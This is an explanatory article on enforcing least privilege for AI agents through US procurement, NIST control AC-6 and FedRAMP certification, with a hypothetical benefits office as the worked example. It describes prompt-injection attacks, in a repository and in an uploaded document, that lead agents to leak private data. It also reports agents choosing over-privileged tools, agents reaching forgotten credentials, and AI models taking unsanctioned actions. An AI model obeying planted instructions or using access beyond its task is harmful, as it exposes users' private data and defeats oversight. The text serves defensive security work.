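# Government purchasing and security certification as ways to enforce least privilege for AI

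## What least privilege means for AI, and how a buyer can require it

Least privilege is the computer security rule that a user, program or device gets only the access its assigned task requires. A backup program, for example, can copy files but not delete them. The rule matters more now that companies and public bodies give AI systems accounts, passwords and software tools, and let them act. A government that wants to limit this access can pass a law. As a very large customer, it can also refuse to buy systems that don't meet its security terms, or forbid its agencies to run them. The most developed examples of this use of purchasing and agency rules are in the United States.

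Since 29 September 2026, many American documents have called these systems "Super Intelligence" or "SI", because the White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) directs federal agencies to use those terms in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that the order keeps the existing legal definition and does not change earlier statutes, regulations or contracts. Agencies were still mixing the two terms in December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

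### Where the rule comes from

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, gives the standard statement of least privilege. It lists eight principles for designing the mechanisms that protect stored information. The sixth is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was that this limits the damage an accident or error can cause. They also expected it to reduce unintended interactions between powerful programs and to leave fewer programs to audit after a misuse. Their example of the same idea outside computing was the military practice of "need-to-know".

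A companion principle, fail-safe defaults, is to start with no access and add each permission (a specific right to read, change or run something) only when there is an argument for it. Saltzer and Schroeder used an airline to show how permissions can differ by job. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent can also print the full passenger list for a flight. The airline may withhold that permission from reservation agents so that a police request for the list goes to the right level of management.

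Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation was a reason to examine the design more closely. A purchasing requirement is stricter because an assessor has to pass or fail somebody on it. Much of the difficulty in the American cases comes from using the principles this way.

### An agent with forty tools

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through software tools, such as by reading files, sending messages or running code. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, the website where programmers store and share code in folders called repositories. The user gives the assistant an access token, which works much like a password. The token is of an older, broader type that lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things,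 in every repository the user can reach. The user then asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, a task that takes two read-only tools on that repository.

An attacker can use any access the token grants beyond what the task needs. Language models sometimes follow instructions in the text they read. In one reported attack, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish the contents. The attacker didn't need to steal a password because the agent already had access. A token restricted to reading that one public repository would have prevented the attack.

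Users hand over the broad token because their next task is to fix a failing build, which means writing code, and the task after that may involve a different repository. A tightly limited agent has to keep asking for more access, and people stop reading the requests. One vendor reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Excess access is also normal across computing. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used 1% of their permissions, and another in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub jobs held more permissions than they needed. Agents do little to correct this on their own. In a test with 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents picked an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, although a tool with fewer privileges would have been enough.

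Cutting the list of tools is only one way to narrow an agent's access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which a limit can sit:

- the tools that the agent can see at all
- whether the current step requires the tool the agent has picked
- the details of the call, such as the recipient of a message or the amount of a payment
- how much data comes back to the model
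- how much authority the agent can hand to a sub-agent, a second agent that does part of the work

A contract that requires only "least privilege" lets the supplier choose the level, and the cheapest choice is probably a shorter tool list. The same paper notes that the field has no agreed criteria for evaluating least-privilege mechanisms, and argues that a fair test would count wrongly refused actions and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented. Buyers also have few products to choose from. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) proposes something like the permission screens on a phone, so that a weather add-on could not read private e-mail, and reports that current agents offer only limited control of this kind. IronClaw, for example, has four coarse permissions.

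### Whose access?

"Access control" in an AI contract can mean limits on three different parties, and the limits are easy to confuse. Suppose a benefits agency rents an AI assistant from a software company. The agency may want to restrict the vendor's staff and systems, so that the company's engineers cannot browse claimants' files or reuse them for another product. It may want to restrict its own caseworkers, so that they open only the cases assigned to them. Or it may want to restrict the AI agent itself, by limiting which files it can open for a given request and whether it can send a letter or change a payment.

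Strict rules for the vendor's engineers don't limit what the agent can do, so a company can vet every employee, log every login and still deliver an agent with forty tools.

Rules for human users only partly affect the agent, and how much depends on where the agent gets its authority. Parkinson and colleagues describe two arrangements. In the first, the agent acts on the user's behalf with authority the user delegates. The caseworker's permissions then set the upper limit for the assistant, which can be far more than a single request needs. In the second, the agent has its own identity, usually a non-user account, which belongs to a program or service instead of a person. Someone must then decide what that account may do, which gives an assessor a list of permissions to inspect. Industry guidance favours a separate identity, but this is often hard to achieve with a general-purpose agent,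 because its tasks vary so much that permissions broad enough for all of them will exceed what any one task requires.

### Limiting access is different from limiting ability

Restricting a model's access doesn't change what it is able to do. A model that can write software for breaking into networks keeps that skill when it has no network connection, but lacks the opportunity to use it. To reduce the skill itself, developers have to work on the model, for instance by leaving material out of its training.

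Restricting an AI agent's access is attractive because it works regardless of how capable or well-behaved the model is. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that nobody can misuse a credential that was never issued, however good the agent is at reasoning or evasion, so the protection should hold as agents grow more capable. That seems right for the missing credential itself, but the argument is weaker for the system around it. Saltzer and Schroeder already knew of penetration exercises on many large systems, all of which had shown that users could write programs to gain unauthorized access, and a more capable agent is presumably better at finding such flaws. The agent may also be able to reach other credentials. Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority as everything it can cause the surrounding system to do,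 including through any credential within its reach, so a forgotten password in a readable file counts.

An agent's ability still matters a great deal within the access it has, because an assistant authorized to send letters can send wrong ones. Least privilege limits how far the harm can spread, but ensuring the quality of the work requires other safeguards.

### Four routes for a buyer

Saltzer and Schroeder remarked in passing that some protection might come from outside the computer, through "contracts, ignorance, or barbed wire fences." Contracts are the most direct route for a buyer. The agency writes the limit into the terms of purchase, and the vendor accepts it by signing. A flow-down term obliges the main contractor to put the same limit into its agreements with subcontractors. This matters in AI because the company that sells the assistant often didn't build the model.

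A certificate applies earlier, before a product enters the market. The main US example is FedRAMP, the federal government's security approval for cloud services. A provider goes through one assessment, and many agencies can rely on the result.

The government can also instruct its own agencies on how to use and buy AI. These instructions bind officials and affect vendors indirectly, when officials change what they ask for. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Pentagon's head of contracting policy sent acquisition leaders a memo on carrying out presidential directives about "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI purchases. The memo deals with a model's output and does not address access, but it shows how internal guidance alone can carry a policy preference from the White House to purchasing officials.

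Private companies most often rely on audit reports. A buyer asks the supplier for an independent examination of its security, commonly a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant judges whether a service company's controls meet published criteria. No government official needs to be involved.

### Why none of them needs a new statute

Congress has already granted the powers that the public routes need. The broadest grant is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. *Federal agency responsibilities*, section 3554 of title 44 of the U.S. Code, requires the head of each agency to protect information and systems in proportion to the risk. This duty extends to information that others hold on the agency's behalf and to systems that a contractor runs for it, which is how the law affects software vendors. Agency heads must also follow federal security standards and the policies of the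 Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office. Section 3553, as published on GovInfo, the government's publishing site, makes the office's director responsible for developing security policies and overseeing how agencies carry them out.

The specific rule on least privilege is AC-6 in the control catalogue of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The statute, Section 3554, mentions neither least privilege nor AI, so officials can adapt the rule to AI agents without asking Congress to change the law.

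Purchasing law lets the government set contract terms. Title 41 of the U.S. Code governs public contracts, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation implements it through common rules and standard clauses. An agency that needs to act quickly can use a class deviation, which departs from those rules for a whole class of contracts, before any formal rulemaking. Section 3554 also ties information security to title 41 by requiring agencies to manage supply chain risks and comply with orders that exclude or remove a product.

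The FedRAMP Authorization Act of 23 December 2022 governs security certification for cloud services. It directs the budget office to issue guidance that includes requirements for agencies to obtain a FedRAMP authorization for the cloud services it covers. FedRAMP dates that guidance, memorandum M-24-15, to July 2024. According to the text on GovInfo, the program's board must set security requirements and update them regularly, in line with NIST's standards. Under the U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies*, an agency must presume that an existing FedRAMP assessment is adequate for its own decision to run the service, but an agency head who finds a "demonstrable need" can demand more than the certificate covers. This exception could matter for AI because an agency worried about an agent's permissions can use it without waiting for the whole program to change.

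The FedRAMP law expires on 23 December 2027 unless Congress renews it. Representative James Walkinshaw of Virginia argues for renewal in Fed Gov Today's *FedRAMP Reauthorization Can Turn Recent Progress Into Lasting Reform*. A lapse would end the board and the presumption of adequacy. The budget office would keep its general powers over information security, which the law expressly leaves unchanged.

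Two companies can agree that one will show the other an audit report. Ordinary contract law makes that agreement enforceable, so no public law is needed.

An official can quickly add a purchasing condition by memo, but the next official can remove it the same way. The condition also doesn't bind a company that doesn't want the government's business.

### Four questions for any requirement

Least-privilege requirements tend to sound alike, but four questions distinguish the strong ones from the weak. Does the requirement limit the access of the vendor, the human users or the agent? Whom does it bind? Who checks compliance, and does the check cover the accounts the agent actually uses? What happens if someone violates the requirement, given that the consequence could range from a note in a file to a lost contract?

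Section 3554 covers unauthorized access, use and disclosure of every sort, which is broad enough to include an agent that publishes private files, but it sets no standard for how few permissions the agent should have had. It binds agency heads directly and contractors only through them. Each agency tests its own controls at least once a year and also undergoes a separate annual evaluation, normally by its inspector general. The agency must have a process for fixing deficiencies and must notify committees of Congress within seven days of concluding that a major incident has occurred. The section contains no fine and no direct consequence for a vendor, so any such consequence has to come from the contract or the certificate.

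## The federal least-privilege control applied to an AI agent

NIST's control catalogue gives the detail behind Section 3554's general duty, in a long list of security requirements that an assessor can check one at a time. The current version is Revision 5 of *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020).

The catalogue's least-privilege control, AC-6, is a single sentence. It requires an organization to give users, and any "processes acting on behalf of users", only the access they need for the tasks it has assigned. The control doesn't mention AI, but the phrase about processes covers AI agents, because a process is a running program. When a caseworker asks an assistant to open a file, and the assistant queries the case database under the caseworker's login, the assistant is a process acting on behalf of a user.

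Some agents run overnight from a non-user account with nobody at the keyboard, so it is less obvious which user they act for. NIST's explanatory discussion of the control covers this case by extending least privilege to system processes, which should run with no more privilege than the organization's missions or business functions require. This test is looser than one based on an assigned task, because paying benefits is a business function and almost every permission in a benefits office serves it.

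Agencies rate each federal system as low, moderate or high according to the harm that a security failure could do, and each rating comes with a starting set of controls called a baseline. STIG Viewer's *Least Privilege*, a compliance website's copy of AC-6, lists the control in only the moderate and high baselines. An agent on a low-rated system could therefore be exempt from AC-6 unless the agency chooses to add it.

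Ten numbered enhancements add detail to AC-6. Many contain blanks, marked "organization-defined", where the agency fills in its own list, role or time period. The blanks let organizations as different as a weather station and a tax authority use the same catalogue, but they also let two agencies satisfy the same enhancement while controlling the same AI agent quite differently.

### A hypothetical benefits office

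Suppose a hypothetical federal benefits office gives a senior caseworker an AI agent. The agent works through the caseworker's account, so it inherits all 40 of the account's permissions. Its task is to check benefit renewal applications and draft letters asking for any missing documents, which requires six permissions. The agent must be able to read the case file, the uploaded documents, the eligibility rules and the list of deadlines, save a draft letter, and add a note to the file.

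| Kind of permission | Caseworker has | Agent needs | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read records | 18 | 4 | 14 |
| Change records | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| Send letters, messages or payments | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Administer security settings | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 40 | 6 | 34 |

The last three permissions exist because the caseworker fills in for the office's system administrator. They let the holder open accounts for temporary staff, change who can see a restricted file, and switch off the alert for bulk downloads.

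The agent fails the basic control because 34 of its permissions are unnecessary for the task. In its discussion of the control, NIST advises organizations to consider creating additional processes, roles and accounts where necessary to achieve least privilege. The office could fix the problem by giving the agent its own account with only the six permissions the task requires.

NIST (2022) issued assessment procedures for Revision 5 that are meant to verify that a control is in place, meets its stated objective and achieves the desired result. Going by the wording of AC-6, an assessor would ask for a written description of the agent's task, a list of its permissions taken from the live system, and a reason for each permission. A sensible assessor would also have the agent try to send a payment and confirm that the system refuses.

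The assessor needs to know how much each permission covers as well as how many permissions the agent has. If the caseworker has 150 open cases, "read the case file" could mean the one file the agent is working on or all 150. If it means all 150, an agent with six permissions can still read 149 files that have nothing to do with the current renewal.

### Applying the enhancements

Enhancement 2 would help even before anyone creates a new account. It requires people with access to security functions to use an ordinary account or role for their other work. The caseworker would have to leave the administrator role before starting the agent, which would then inherit 37 permissions instead of 40. The assessor could ask to see both roles and check which one was active when the agent ran.

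Enhancement 7 requires the organization to review the privileges of chosen roles or classes of users, confirm that they still need them, and remove or reassign those they don't. STIG Viewer's *Review of User Privileges* lists this enhancement in the moderate and high baselines too. The agency decides how often to review and whom to include. FedRAMP's version for cloud services requires a review of all users with privileges at least once a year, according to a vendor's copy, Cloudaware's *AC-6(7) Review of User Privileges*.

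If the agent works through the caseworker's account, the review can easily miss the agent's excess permissions. A supervisor sees that the caseworker uses all 40 permissions and approves the list. That is correct for the caseworker, but nobody has checked what the agent needs. A separate account would make the 34 extra permissions obvious, provided the agency had included non-user accounts among the classes it reviews.

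A yearly review is also infrequent for software. An agent that handles 200 renewals a working day and gains an unnecessary permission just after one review would handle about 50,000 files before the next. The assessor would want the dated record of the last review, the permission lists before and after it, and proof that someone removed the permissions the reviewer rejected.

**Logging.** Enhancement 9 requires the system to log every use of a privileged function. NIST's examples of privileged functions include creating accounts and disabling or altering security controls, so all three of the caseworker's administrative permissions count. The log is meant to help detect misuse by authorized users or by outsiders who have taken over an account. But if the agent shares the caseworker's login, the log would show the caseworker's name even if the agent had switched off the download alert.

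Cutting the agent to six permissions solves that problem but leaves a gap in logging. None of the six is a privileged function, so enhancement 9 no longer requires a record of anything the agent does. It could read all 150 case files in a minute and leave the log empty. To capture ordinary reading and writing, the agency would have to use the catalogue's separate controls on audit records, which NIST lists as related. A useful log would include the agent's own name, the file it opened, and the person who asked for the work.

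Under Enhancement 8, the agency lists software that must not run at a higher privilege level than the person running it. NIST is concerned that a user could otherwise gain, through the software, privileges that the agency never assigned to that user.

The agent with 40 permissions satisfies enhancement 8 because the caseworker also has 40, even though the enhancement seems made for AI agents. Enhancement 8 compares the software's privileges with its user's, whereas the basic control compares them with what the task requires. An agent that inherits all of its user's permissions will therefore usually satisfy the enhancement, even if it needs few of them.

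An agent with few permissions can still violate the control. Suppose the office gives the agent a separate account with only the six permissions it needs, and lets a trainee use it. The trainee has 12 permissions, but adding notes to case files isn't one of them. The agent can add notes, so the trainee can get one added by asking. On a natural reading, this breaks enhancement 8, even though the trainee has more permissions overall. To prevent it, the system can allow only actions permitted to both the agent and the person asking, which leaves the agent five of its six permissions when the trainee uses it. The assessor would check that the agent is on the agency's list of restricted software, then watch a trainee request a note and see whether the system blocks it.

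Failing any of these checks wouldn't automatically stop the agent. The finding goes to an agency official, who can accept the risk and let the system run despite a known weakness. This decision is called an authorization to operate. The inspector general's annual evaluation gives an outsider another chance to notice the problem, if it looks at the account the agent uses.

### Who decides what the task is?

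All of this depends on the task description, which AC-6 leaves to the agency. The office could describe the task as "check renewal applications for missing documents", which requires six permissions, or as "help the caseworker manage cases", which would require most of the 37 non-administrative permissions. Both might be honest descriptions of the same product. An assessor can compare the permissions with the task as written, but has little basis in AC-6 for calling the task too broad.

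The control leaves it to the agency to describe the AI agent's task, which makes sense because the agency knows its work better than a standards body does. But the agency is also under pressure to describe the task broadly, because a general assistant does more for the money and needs fewer adjustments later. The task description can therefore matter more than any of the control's ten enhancements, and a buyer who wants least privilege should probably put that description in the contract.

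### When the needs change partway through

Suppose one application includes a pay slip from a second employer, and the wage records that would confirm it are in another database. The agent now needs a seventh permission, for this file and perhaps one in fifty of the others. The office could grant it permanently, though the agent wouldn't need it for 98% of files. It could have the agent ask the caseworker each time. Or the system could grant access to one wage record and withdraw it when the agent finishes the file.

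The third choice fits AC-6 best, but the control has no instructions for it, and NIST itself treats the problem as unsolved. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", and whether access rules can change automatically when an agent gains new tools or data. They also asked about agents that combine information from several sources into one answer, where the system has to work out how sensitive the combination is and whether the user may see it.

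Some of the technical parts exist. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, mentions Rich Authorization Requests, a specification that lets software request detailed permissions as needed, instead of the coarse, fixed ones in a traditional access token. It also mentions Transaction Tokens, which are still in development and are meant to carry details of the original authorization along a chain of people and agents, so that authority narrows at each handover.

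Asking the caseworker every time is simpler, but it wears people down, as the 93% approval rate in Parkinson and colleagues' example suggests. The NIST post compares the danger to an attack in which criminals send login requests to someone's phone until the person approves one to make the requests stop.

An agent's permissions can also last longer than its work. AC-12, another control in the catalogue, ends a user's session after a period of inactivity or another trigger the agency chooses, and the programs running in that session stop too. NIST makes an exception for processes that the user specifically created to continue after the session ends. If a caseworker has an agent start a batch of renewals at five o'clock and then goes home, that exception applies, and the agent can keep its access all night unless the office sets a separate time limit.

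### Misuse of access that the agent should have

An agent with exactly the six permissions it needs can still make serious mistakes. It could put the wrong deadline in a letter, causing an applicant to lose benefits. A malicious instruction hidden in an uploaded document could lead it to copy private details from one case file into a letter about another. In both cases the agent uses only permissions that the office meant it to have, so an assessor checking AC-6 would find nothing wrong.

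AI developers acknowledge this limit. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without authorizing everything it might do there. An agent might also continue where a person or conventional software would stop. OpenAI holds whoever deployed the agent, in this example the benefits office, responsible for the outcome.

The catalogue offers some help through AC-5, the control on separation of duties, which aims to make abuse difficult unless two parties cooperate. In the benefits office, the agent can write a letter but has no permission to send it. The caseworker must send it, and can catch a wrong deadline by reading it first. However, AC-5 fits agents less well than AC-6 does, because it requires the agency to identify which duties of "individuals" need separating. Its discussion also mentions roles, so an agency could treat "letter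 drafter" and "letter sender" as separate roles and give an agent only the first, though the control does not require this.

### The unfinished adaptation to AI

A NIST project on control overlays could settle some of these questions. An overlay adapts the control catalogue to one kind of system, for example by choosing controls, filling in blanks and explaining how to apply them. An overlay for AI agents could recommend a separate account for each agent, list agents as restricted software under enhancement 8, and suggest a review period shorter than a year. This would give agencies a common starting point and assessors a firmer basis for objecting.

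The project started as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. Its page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, records these steps:

- On 14 August 2025, NIST released a concept paper for comment and opened an online discussion group.
- On 8 January 2026, it published an annotated outline for one type of system, predictive AI, ahead of a workshop the following week. Comments received by 13 February could influence the first public draft.
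- On 20 October 2026, it changed the project's name to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, or COSIS, to follow the president's order on terminology. Earlier documents kept their old wording.

The page proposes five overlays: one each for generative assistants, predictive systems, AI developers, single agents and groups of agents. As the page stood on 2 December 2026, more than 15 months after the concept paper, NIST had published neither agent overlay. The only outline was for predictive AI, which typically produces a score or forecast for someone else to act on. In the benefits office, that might be an estimate of how likely an application is to contain an error. Excess permissions are a smaller worry with such a system than with an agent that can change the file.

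AC-6 already applies to processes acting for users, so it covers agents despite the delay. But the delay leaves each agency to interpret the control for itself. One may review its agents' permissions weekly while another never lists agents for review, and an assessor could find that both followed their own definitions.

### Guidance on agent identity

Booth and colleagues, who wrote the February concept paper, are working on how to identify an agent and tie its actions to a person. They work at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, a part of NIST that builds working examples from commercial products. They took comments until 2 April 2026 and plan a practice guide based on laboratory demonstrations. They propose to start with agents that an organization runs on its own systems, where it has more control, and to leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The first guide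 might therefore help the benefits office with its own agent but not with an applicant's agent that logs in to file a claim.

The August blog post drew on those comments. Many of the problems it describes are old. People share their passwords with agents, and developers give agents long-lived keys that work for anyone who finds them. Some people run an agent on their own computer under their own account, which lets it impersonate them and use all their access. NIST recommends treating each agent as a separate entity, with its own identifier, credentials and permissions tied to the person or system operating it. According to the post, existing standards make short-lived, tightly limited credentials possible.

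The post also warns that an agent under tight limits may still exploit a flaw or pick up a forgotten credential, so organizations need to manage all their credentials properly, not only the agent's. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series on 27 October.

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives similar advice. On 20 August 2026, it published interim recommendations after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned or unintended actions. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that the NCSC wants each agent to have a distinct identity and only the credentials its task requires. DIGIT adds in its account of the advice that these credentials should have the shortest workable lifetime.

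The NCSC goes further than AC-6 in several ways. It counts already logged-in sessions when considering the damage an agent could do, so an agency should include them when listing the agent's access. For higher-risk uses, it recommends a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what the agent can reach, with network connections blocked by default where possible. Named people should be responsible for the agent, and the organization should be able to halt it immediately. In the benefits office, this could mean credentials that expire after each renewal and a supervisor who can cut off the agent's access to the case database.

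In May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand had already published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It suggests considering lower-risk alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, including dropping processes that have little value. At the benefits office, if a renewal always needs the same five documents, an ordinary program could compare the uploads with a checklist. Its permissions would be much easier to set, because its designers know in advance everything it will do.

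The NIST posts and the British and joint advice are guidance, so they create no new duty for a federal agency, and an assessor can't fail a system merely for ignoring them. The NCSC also describes its August advice as provisional and intends to replace it with formal guidance. But a federal agency can make such advice binding on itself by writing it into the blanks of AC-6. If the benefits office defined "AI agents" as a class of users and "weekly" as the review period under enhancement 7, an assessor could ask for last week's review and record a failure if there wasn't one.

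## FedRAMP certification of AI cloud services

When an agency rents an AI assistant over the internet, the model runs on the vendor's computers, where the agency's own assessor can't list accounts or test permissions. The government addresses this problem through FedRAMP's shared assessment.

FedRAMP launched its current rules, the Consolidated Rules for 2026, on 24 June 2026. They become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027, according to the trade news site MeriTalk. The rules use "certification" where older documents use "authorization". This helps to separate FedRAMP's certification of a product from the decision to authorize a system to operate and accept the risk of running it, which only an agency can make.

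### From application to use

A provider first lists its service on FedRAMP's public marketplace and then assembles a package of evidence. FedRAMP's certification rules require the package to contain an overview, a Security Decision Record covering the individual requirements, and a real or sample copy of the report that customers will later receive. The provider must have checked within the previous seven days that the package matches the service as it currently runs.

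Next, an independent firm recognized by FedRAMP assesses the service. FedRAMP expects the firm to explain what it examined and how, where the security measures worked as described, and where they failed or remained in dispute. The provider includes these findings in its package. FedRAMP then reviews the package and, if satisfied, certifies the service in one of four classes.

| Class | Older level | Independent assessment in past 3 months | Automated checks per indicator (20x) | Past results (20x) |
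|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| B | Low | Required | At least 1, recommended | Recommended |
| C | Moderate | Required | At least 2 | 6 months |
| D | High | Required | At least 4 | 18 months |

The last two columns apply to 20x, the newer of FedRAMP's two kinds of certification. A new service without six months of results can still apply for Class C if it has the means to collect them.

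The classes show how much information the provider shares and how much reporting it commits to. They are not safety grades. In a May 2026 preview of the rules, FedRAMP wrote that certification "does not determine how secure a cloud service provider is".

Class A is the easiest FedRAMP certification to get. A provider can qualify with a SOC 2 Type II report from the past year if it also addresses a short list of FedRAMP rules and seven Key Security Indicators. Neither of the two indicators on least privilege is among the seven. FedRAMP advises agencies not to use a Class A service for more than 12 months unless the provider is seeking a higher class. An agency could therefore use an AI service for a year before FedRAMP required any evidence on those two indicators.

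After a service is certified, FedRAMP's rules still require an agency to issue its own authorization to operate for any federal system that uses it. The agency must also send FedRAMP a copy of the authorization letter.

After that, the provider reports every three months. Under the older practice, it filed a monthly list of known weaknesses and planned fixes. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), the new report includes security recommendations, the agencies using the service directly, and any reported incidents or a statement that there were none. An independent assessor normally returns once a year.

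FedRAMP says that agencies "should" review each report, a change from "must" in the May preview. An agency that does not review the reports therefore no longer breaks a rule.

### Documents or measurements

The older kind of certification, Rev5, is named after Revision 5 of the NIST catalogue. The provider describes how it meets each control. According to FedRAMP's definitions, Rev5 relies on "documented plans", while 20x relies on "measured outcomes".

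Rev5 can be specific. At the high level, for example, it limits a privileged account to three simultaneous sessions and an ordinary account to two. A 20x indicator is a sentence or so describing a result, and the provider decides how to achieve and measure it. To show that former employees lose their access, a Rev5 provider might submit its procedure and some sample records. A 20x provider seeking Class C might compare its account list with its personnel list every night, add a second automated check, and keep six months of results. FedRAMP's definitions don't allow generative AI to produce the data that serves as a factual record of a system's state, so a provider can't rely on a chatbot's description of its settings.

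For least privilege, 20x covers more services than Rev5 does. The control list for Rev5 Class B omits AC-6, the least-privilege control, while 20x recommends but does not require that providers in Classes B, C and D apply every indicator to everything in their assessment scope. 20x gives assessors better evidence, but its requirement is vaguer because it leaves out the detail of AC-6's ten enhancements.

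The wording of 20x will matter more each year, because FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027. Existing ones will last until at least the end of 2028.

### The two least-privilege indicators

FedRAMP's *Identity and Access Management* (2026) contains both indicators. KSI-IAM-ELP, "Ensuring Least Privilege", requires access measures which ensure that "each user or device can only access the resources they need." KSI-IAM-JIT, "Authorizing Just-in-Time", requires a "least-privileged, role and attribute-based, and just-in-time" way of granting access for "all user and non-user accounts and services". The provider must persistently review both.

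An AI agent is not obviously a user or a device. If it works through a caseworker's login, an assessor applying ELP could pass the account because the caseworker needs it, as in a yearly privilege review. JIT fits an agent with its own non-user account better, and it is also stricter. Role-based access depends on the account's job, while attribute-based access can also depend on facts such as which case is open. Just-in-time access lasts only while a task needs it, so the benefits office's agent could get a single wage record for a single file.

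The indicators' names are misleading, because "Ensuring Least Privilege" (ELP) has the weaker connection to AC-6, the federal least-privilege control. FedRAMP lists related NIST controls under each indicator. Both lists include AC-6, but ELP's list has two of AC-6's ten enhancements and JIT's has eight. FedRAMP updated both lists on 13 October 2026 to add enhancement 8, which concerns software that runs with more privileges than its user. Assessors can use the lists to interpret an indicator, but being listed does not make a control a separate requirement.

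Two neighbouring indicators also affect agents. One requires secure login methods for non-user accounts, and the other requires the provider to disable or secure privileged accounts after suspicious activity. As with AC-6's logging rule, an agent that only reads files and saves drafts might not count as privileged.

### The provider's service and the agency's files

Even a strict reading of JIT leaves most of the benefits office's problem unsolved, because FedRAMP assesses only the provider's service. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) tells the provider to identify everything likely to handle federal customer data or affect its security. These systems, people and procedures make up the service that FedRAMP certifies. For a rented AI assistant, they would normally include the servers that run the model, the stored conversations, and the engineers who can access them. The benefits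 office's case database belongs to the office, so it falls outside the assessment.

If the office connects the certified assistant to that database with a login that carries 40 permissions, the vendor may still meet both indicators for its own engineers and internal services, and its certificate would remain valid. The office granted the excess permissions in its own system.

OpenAI describes a similar division for its business customers. According to its *Workspace agents security overview*, the data an agent can reach depends on permissions in the source system, the access given to connected apps, the connections and actions an administrator has enabled, and how the agent logs in. The customer controls much of this. According to OpenAI's administrator instructions, which also mention FedRAMP workspaces, the customer chooses which apps each role can use.

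Under FedRAMP, agencies must review the provider's security guide and configure the relevant settings. FedRAMP's *Secure Configuration Guide* (2026) requires providers to explain the security settings that only top-level administrators can change. It only recommends that they explain the settings available to less privileged accounts and set safe defaults. A provider's guide might therefore omit a setting that lets an ordinary caseworker connect a mailbox to the assistant.

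Some AI agents could fall outside FedRAMP. Its rules exclude software that an agency installs on its own systems and the cloud provider doesn't fully manage. FedRAMP's examples include mobile apps and "agents", which in this setting traditionally means small helper programs. A desktop AI agent that meets the same conditions would be excluded, even though it may be able to open every file on an employee's computer. The provider can add security material about such software to its package, but must mark it as uncertified.

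The agency's authorization to operate is therefore the natural place to check an AI agent's permissions. The agency can apply AC-6, NIST's least-privilege control, but NIST has not yet published its overlays for AI agents.

### Which AI services have come through

FedRAMP began to move some AI products up the queue on 18 August 2025. FedRAMP's criteria covered conversational AI for routine use by federal workers. A product needed:

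- business features such as single sign-on and role-based access control
- a guarantee of data separation, so that model information from training on a customer's data wouldn't leave the customer's environment without permission
- demand from at least five major agencies, or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers
- a place on the government's main purchasing schedule
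- the ability to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

The criteria include role-based access control, which restricts the agency's employees, and data separation, which restricts the vendor, but nothing in them restricts what the AI itself can do with a user's access. This omission was reasonable for a chatbot that only answers questions, but it matters more once the same product can open files and send messages. The first product on the list was OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise.

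*FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that the 20x program had grown by 3 November 2026. Seven products had Class A certificates, and twelve had Class B certificates from the pilot phase, including Google's Gemini for Government. ChatGPT and more than a dozen other products had Class C pilot certificates. Nearly 100 products had started the certification process, including some from Anthropic. These totals cover cloud services of every kind, so they overstate the number of AI products.

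Perplexity, which sells an AI service that searches the live web and cites sources in its answers, had just become the first company to earn a full Class C certificate under the new rules. The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, and the Department of Agriculture can use the service. Web pages can contain malicious instructions, so it matters what else an agency connects to it.

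The number of certified products also affects whether an agency can require certification. Memorandum M-24-15, the White House budget office's policy on FedRAMP, lets an agency make certification a condition of winning a contract only if enough vendors can compete or a legal exception applies. If few products in a field are certified, the agency may have to accept bids from uncertified vendors and address certification later.

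### What a new model or feature triggers

AI products change faster than most software that agencies buy. In August 2026 OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available to government users through ChatGPT Enterprise, which already had FedRAMP approval. The release came weeks after one of the models was involved in an autonomous cyberattack (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*).

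FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) tells providers to sort changes by type. Routine changes, such as ordinary security patches, need no notice. The provider must give notice of an "adaptive" change within 10 business days after finishing it. For a "transformative" change, the provider must announce its initial plans at least 30 business days ahead and its final plans at least 10 business days ahead, then report after finishing the change and after checking it. Only a change that would move the whole service into another class requires a new assessment.

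In FedRAMP's examples, adding a model to an approved AI service is an adaptive change, as long as it doesn't expose federal data to new services. Adding an AI capability that affects federal data in a different way, such as one that brings in another company's service or trains on agency data, is a transformative change.

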